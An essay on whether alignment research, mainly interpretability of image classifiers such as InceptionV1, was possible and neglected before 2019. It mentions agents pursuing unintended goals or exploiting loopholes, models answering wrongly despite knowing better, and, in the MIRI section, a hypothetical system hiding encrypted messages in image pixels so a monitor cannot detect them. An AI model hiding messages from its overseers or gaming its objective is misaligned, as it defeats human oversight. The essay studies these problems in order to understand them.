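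The classifiers taught people very little about misalignment itself, though a classifier can learn the wrong rule. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) repeats a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich about a network that identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. His laboratory had made the slides for each type on different days, and the network was telling them apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides. Like the dumbbells with arms attached, this is a simple error related to misalignment, but the network had no goal. If "alignment" applies only to systems with goals, then interpreting classifiers doesn't show much about whether alignment research was possible before 2019.

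### The case for an early start

Very little of the work required a recent model. InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and took little computing power to train, and studying a trained network takes even less. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah pointed out that many groups can study a model that one group has trained. Ten years after InceptionV1's release, Gorton found new curve features in it with a technique based on much older mathematics, which suggests that people could have gone further sooner.

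*Transparency and AGI safety*, a post written shortly before *Curve Circuits* came out, explains why somebody would have had to do this kind of work eventually. Suppose developers have given a system the right objective, but it then meets a situation unlike its training. The post considers three ways to guard against bad behaviour:

1. Search for inputs that make the system fail, and train it on them. This can't guarantee that the search will find every failure.
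2. Prove that no input can make it fail. This requires a description of all the possible inputs, which gets harder as systems take in more of the world.
3. Understand what the system is computing.

The post describes this argument as "in no way a proof", since there may be a fourth way nobody has thought of. If the argument is right, people had to learn to read networks at some point, and they could start on a small one. The post also lists limits of the circuits group's work up to then. The group had mostly studied medium-sized convolutional networks, people had to judge for themselves what each neuron detected, and the method assumed a network's parts were separate enough to study one at a time.

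### Viruses, bacteria and networks

Early research on weak systems is useful only if its findings also hold for stronger ones. Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote the comparison of attention heads, argued in 2022 that findings about neural networks generalize surprisingly far, even when larger models suddenly gain new abilities.

Steinhardt's best example is adversarial examples, which researchers discovered in image classifiers in 2013. Since then, developers have started pretraining networks on huge datasets, and some networks have learned to do a task from a few examples in a prompt. Yet as far as he knew, every neural network was still vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the main partial remedy was the same for all of them. He also mentions papers from around 2016 which found that pretrained networks need fewer labelled examples for a new task, and fewer still with more pretraining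 data. Anyone who took that trend seriously could have expected the later models that learn from only a handful of examples.

He compares this with the phage group, biologists who wanted the simplest system they could find and chose viruses that infect bacteria. Most biologists worked on more complex organisms, and some doubted that they could learn much from viruses. The phage group's discoveries included restriction enzymes, which became the foundation of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod later studied the bacterium *E. coli* and worked out how genes regulate each other.

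Findings might generalize more widely in biology than in neural network research, because all living things share ancestors and neural networks don't. Steinhardt accepts some of this but thinks it makes the phage group's choice look more obvious than it was, since people often see why a finding generalizes only after it has done so.

One reader had a better objection. The phage group already knew a lot about the complex organisms it hoped to explain, while AI researchers are more like aliens who study *E. coli* to learn about humans without ever having met one. The aliens might wrongly conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two, as *E. coli* does.

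Some findings from the vision work, such as superposition, turned out to matter in language models. Others, such as rotated copies of detectors and grids of weights that look like small pictures, did not carry over. Nobody in 2020 could have been sure which findings would last. Early research can still save time by giving later researchers an idea of what to check first, although they still have to check it.

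Steinhardt also predicted that a network that does well on varied training data will extend what it has learned to unfamiliar situations in one of a few reasonable ways, not at random. For example, a network trained on American streets and given a French sign will probably ignore the text or treat the sign as a similar American one. Developers would then need little extra information to pick out the behaviour they want. Choosing between eight equally plausible rules takes three yes-or-no answers, while choosing between a trillion takes about 40.

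The CoinRun agent fits this quite well. "Get the coin" and "get to the end of the level" were both reasonable rules, and a single yes-or-no answer would have distinguished them. The agent couldn't get that answer from any number of training levels, because the coin was always at the end.

A model's outputs alone can't show whether it is deceiving its trainers. Steinhardt thought there was a good chance that better interpretability tools could. He didn't expect measurement to work on a deceptive AI much smarter than people, and he wanted to use measurement to avoid training one.

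In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah had given a more personal reason for doing experiments. He said he had often been wrong about safety, and that theorizing about it a priori "can really easily lead you astray". This seems fair, but experiments can mislead people too, as his own forecast about interpretability shows.

### A classifier can't lie

An image classifier does not make plans and has no incentive to mislead anyone. If the main danger is a capable system that hides its goals, studying InceptionV1 might teach you nothing about it.

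In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) makes a similar point about programs that plan far better than a classifier. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its theoretical work on alignment. He wrote that chess and Go programs like Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason only about a board, so they wouldn't try to take over the world even with implausibly large amounts of computing power. He thought some alignment problems don't arise until a system reasons about the real world, though he admitted he couldn't say precisely what that means.

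Olah agreed that some problems only appear in larger models. He told 80,000 Hours that the largest language models of 2021 would sometimes give a wrong answer even though they demonstrably had the information to answer correctly. He called this lying "in some sense", then suggested that "bullshit" might be more accurate. Researchers couldn't have observed it in smaller models, which struggled to produce coherent text.

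The usual reply is that researchers have to learn to interpret a network before they can check it for deception. They can make their beginners' mistakes on a classifier, such as trusting a striking picture or mistaking a fur detector for a dog detector. This is a good reason to develop methods on classifiers, but it can't show whether those methods work on a model that has learned to defeat them, because classifiers don't learn to do that.

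The objection applies to classifiers but not to every model of the period. Taylor and colleagues cite 2013 work on a fairly weak game-playing learner as an example of a program that exploits loopholes instead of doing what its designers wanted. The CoinRun agent was small too. Researchers could have studied unintended goals before 2019, but they would have had to use agents instead of image classifiers.

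### Would language models have taught the same lessons?

Researchers might have reached the same ideas by studying language models, without the work on InceptionV1. Superposition and sparse autoencoders both had roots outside vision research. If researchers would have reached these ideas anyway, the vision work was valuable only for the time it saved.

The vision work probably saved some time. Most neurons in a language model's MLP layers responded to a mix of unrelated things, so researchers who started there would have had less reason to think anyone could understand a network's internals. The vision work gave language model researchers an example of success, and it helped draw Neel Nanda to the field.

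But nobody can test how the field would have developed without image classifiers. Many of its ideas also had other sources, so it seems more likely that the vision work brought them forward by a few years than that the field wouldn't exist without it. *Transparency and AGI safety* adds that early safety research is probably worth less if powerful AI is far away, since people working closer to the time will know better what they need.

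### Picking the winner afterwards

Researchers tried many things between 2013 and 2018, and this is one of the few that grew into a field. Suppose there were 20 lines of research, each with only a 10% chance of becoming useful for alignment. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88

So you would expect to find a success story even if every one of the 20 lines of research had been a poor bet. Showing that useful research was possible in practice requires some evidence that people at the time could have picked the line that worked out.

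There is some evidence that researchers saw this kind of work as relevant to AI safety before 2019. In March and April 2015, before DeepDream, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy interviewed Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt about machine learning. According to its notes, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), they thought getting enough attention for problems such as transparent AI was more important than speeding up machine learning in general. The notes define transparency as making it possible for a programmer to understand the reasoning behind a prediction, which is close to what the vision work later attempted. The next year, Taylor and colleagues cited several papers on visualizing neural networks as preliminary work that might help people oversee AI systems.

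These documents answer part of the objection, but they don't single out interpretability. The 2015 notes list transparent AI among more than 20 areas where progress was likely or hoped for, including online dating and call centres. Olah was already visualizing networks, so he was also recommending his own field. In the 2016 agenda, visualization appears as background to one of eight problems. A funder who read both would have had reason to support interpretability, but also many other areas.

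The 2016 agenda also shows how hard it was to choose good research problems. About a year later, its first author, Jessica Taylor, explained in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* that progress had been slow. The authors had mostly chosen problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong feeling that they could make progress on them. Her main attempt, on how a system can notice that its training data leave a question open, looked in retrospect like a dead end. She concluded that researchers should follow strong intuitions about what is solvable. By that rule, interpretability was a good choice, because a surprising number of InceptionV1's neurons already made sense when the circuits work began.

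### Olah's case for the largest models

By 2021, Olah was arguing for safety research on the largest models available, which seems to count against his earlier work. He told 80,000 Hours that larger models were more or less inevitable and differed in kind from small ones. He called playing catch-up "a losing game" and estimated that researchers who study other people's models work one to three years behind the leading developers.

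He illustrated the advantage with made-up numbers. Suppose one lab spends 5% of its effort on safety and another spends 50%, but only the second does its safety research on the largest models, where each hour achieves 20 times as much. The second lab puts in 10 times the safety effort, so it achieves 200 times as much for the same total effort. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the factor of 20 is roughly right, which he didn't claim to know. When he made this argument, he was also helping to start Anthropic, a company that was based on it and was hiring.

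By this standard, the circuits group was badly behind, since it spent 2020 studying a network from 2014. But Olah thought careful research on small models could still teach people about large ones. He believed small circuits gave researchers a foundation, because they could be sure they had understood something that small. He contrasted this with OpenAI's work on CLIP, which had needed access to a state-of-the-art model.

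These positions are compatible if researchers learn methods on small models and then look for problems in large ones, which is roughly what Olah did. This supports starting early with classifiers, but it also means the most important discoveries about misalignment might have had to wait for better models.

### What the theorists said

MIRI's own documents show mixed views on the value of experiments, including some support for them. The talk behind MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) starts from the premise that future general AI may have a lot in common with present-day machine learning. Taylor and colleagues write that they expect alignment to need both theoretical and applied research, and they call *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* valuable.

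They did set a demanding standard. A solution had to work for systems much more capable than any that existed, and it couldn't rely on the system failing to think of a particular strategy. They called more transparent systems "a good first step" towards human oversight, but said existing work hadn't dealt with systems that might manipulate their supervisors.

One of their examples shows why they wanted more than a check on outputs. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure A isn't sending secret messages. A encrypts a message so that only a third system can read it, then hides it in the least significant digits of the pixel values, which would look random anyway. B can't tell these pictures from ordinary ones, even if B is smarter than A, but looking inside A might reveal the encryption step. The vision work involved nothing this hard, since InceptionV1 wasn't hiding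 anything.

By 2018, MIRI had become more pessimistic about ordinary neural networks. Soares wrote that even after major progress on making current systems robust, a general AI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be transparent from the start. It still planned to test its ideas by writing software, but intended to keep most results private. Soares still recommended the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as places to work.

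The claim that networks are "too opaque" is partly empirical, and the circuits group tested it more directly than anyone else at the time. The curve circuit shows that people can understand part of a network. This doesn't refute Soares, because he was talking about aligning a whole system, and nobody has completely understood even InceptionV1.

Soares's central worry also gives theorists a reason to care about interpretability. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but they ended up with goals of their own and invented birth control. He feared that gradient descent might similarly produce a system whose internal goals differ from the ones its developers trained it for. Theory alone can't settle whether this happens, because that depends on what training produces. Theory is still needed, though, because anyone looking for goals inside a network needs a clear idea of what would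 count as one. Soares thought people were still too confused to name the alignment problem precisely, and Steinhardt agreed that safety would need both experiments and conceptual arguments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of Taylor's co-authors, was harsher about interpretability in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He wrote that nobody knew what was going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of modern AI. He argued that even if people could see that a moderately capable system was planning to kill them, they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable one that wasn't, and a less careful developer might go ahead anyway. He also warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect, the same problem that arises when penalizing a network's arm detectors.

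Olah had already partly replied in 2021. He thought people find it very hard to coordinate around an abstract danger, and that compelling examples of unsafe systems would make them more willing to act. If large models were too dangerous to build, he saw such examples as the only realistic route to a dramatic slowdown. Yudkowsky's objection is that interpretability wouldn't be enough to prevent a disaster. Even if he is right, researchers could have done useful work before 2019.

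In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the proposed ways interpretability might reduce risk and found most of them weak. He thought that using it to audit models for deception was out of reach, that measures to prevent deception were more workable, and that too many junior researchers were choosing the field. His criticism concerns priorities in 2023, when interpretability had become popular. The field may well have had too few researchers in 2016 and too many in 2023.

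### Possible, neglected and worth more effort

The claim that alignment research was possible before 2019 is much weaker than the claim that people neglected it, and neither implies that more of it would have helped.

There is decent evidence that machine learning as a whole neglected transparency and similar goals. Open Philanthropy's 2015 notes describe work on them as "fairly limited" compared with work on accuracy. Alignment was also a tiny field. Soares counted only four teams dedicated to its technical problems in 2018, including his own.

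It is less clear whether safety researchers in particular neglected experiments. Two of Soares's four teams were inside OpenAI and DeepMind, which built machine learning systems. He also thought that most activity motivated by worries about general AI was really outreach or field-building, so theory may not have been what was crowding out experiments. But Taylor describes one case of the mismatch critics complain about. She recalls deciding around March 2016 that safety researchers should spend more time thinking about machine learning. Even then, she says, she strongly preferred theory, and the problems on her agenda didn't suit a purely theoretical approach.

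Extra researchers would have helped only if they had worked on the right things. Steinhardt estimated that a typical research group puts in about 15,000 hours a year, so four more groups working from 2015 to 2020 would have added 300,000 hours. With that much time, they could have mapped many more circuits and tried sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 years before Gorton did.

They could also have spent it on heat maps that barely depend on what a network has learned, or on prettier pictures that help people no more than photographs do. Steinhardt had complained in the 2015 interview that machine learning papers were full of experiments from which readers learned very little. The first test of whether feature visualization helps people needed only ten participants, and a few tests like that in 2016 might have been more useful than another four groups.
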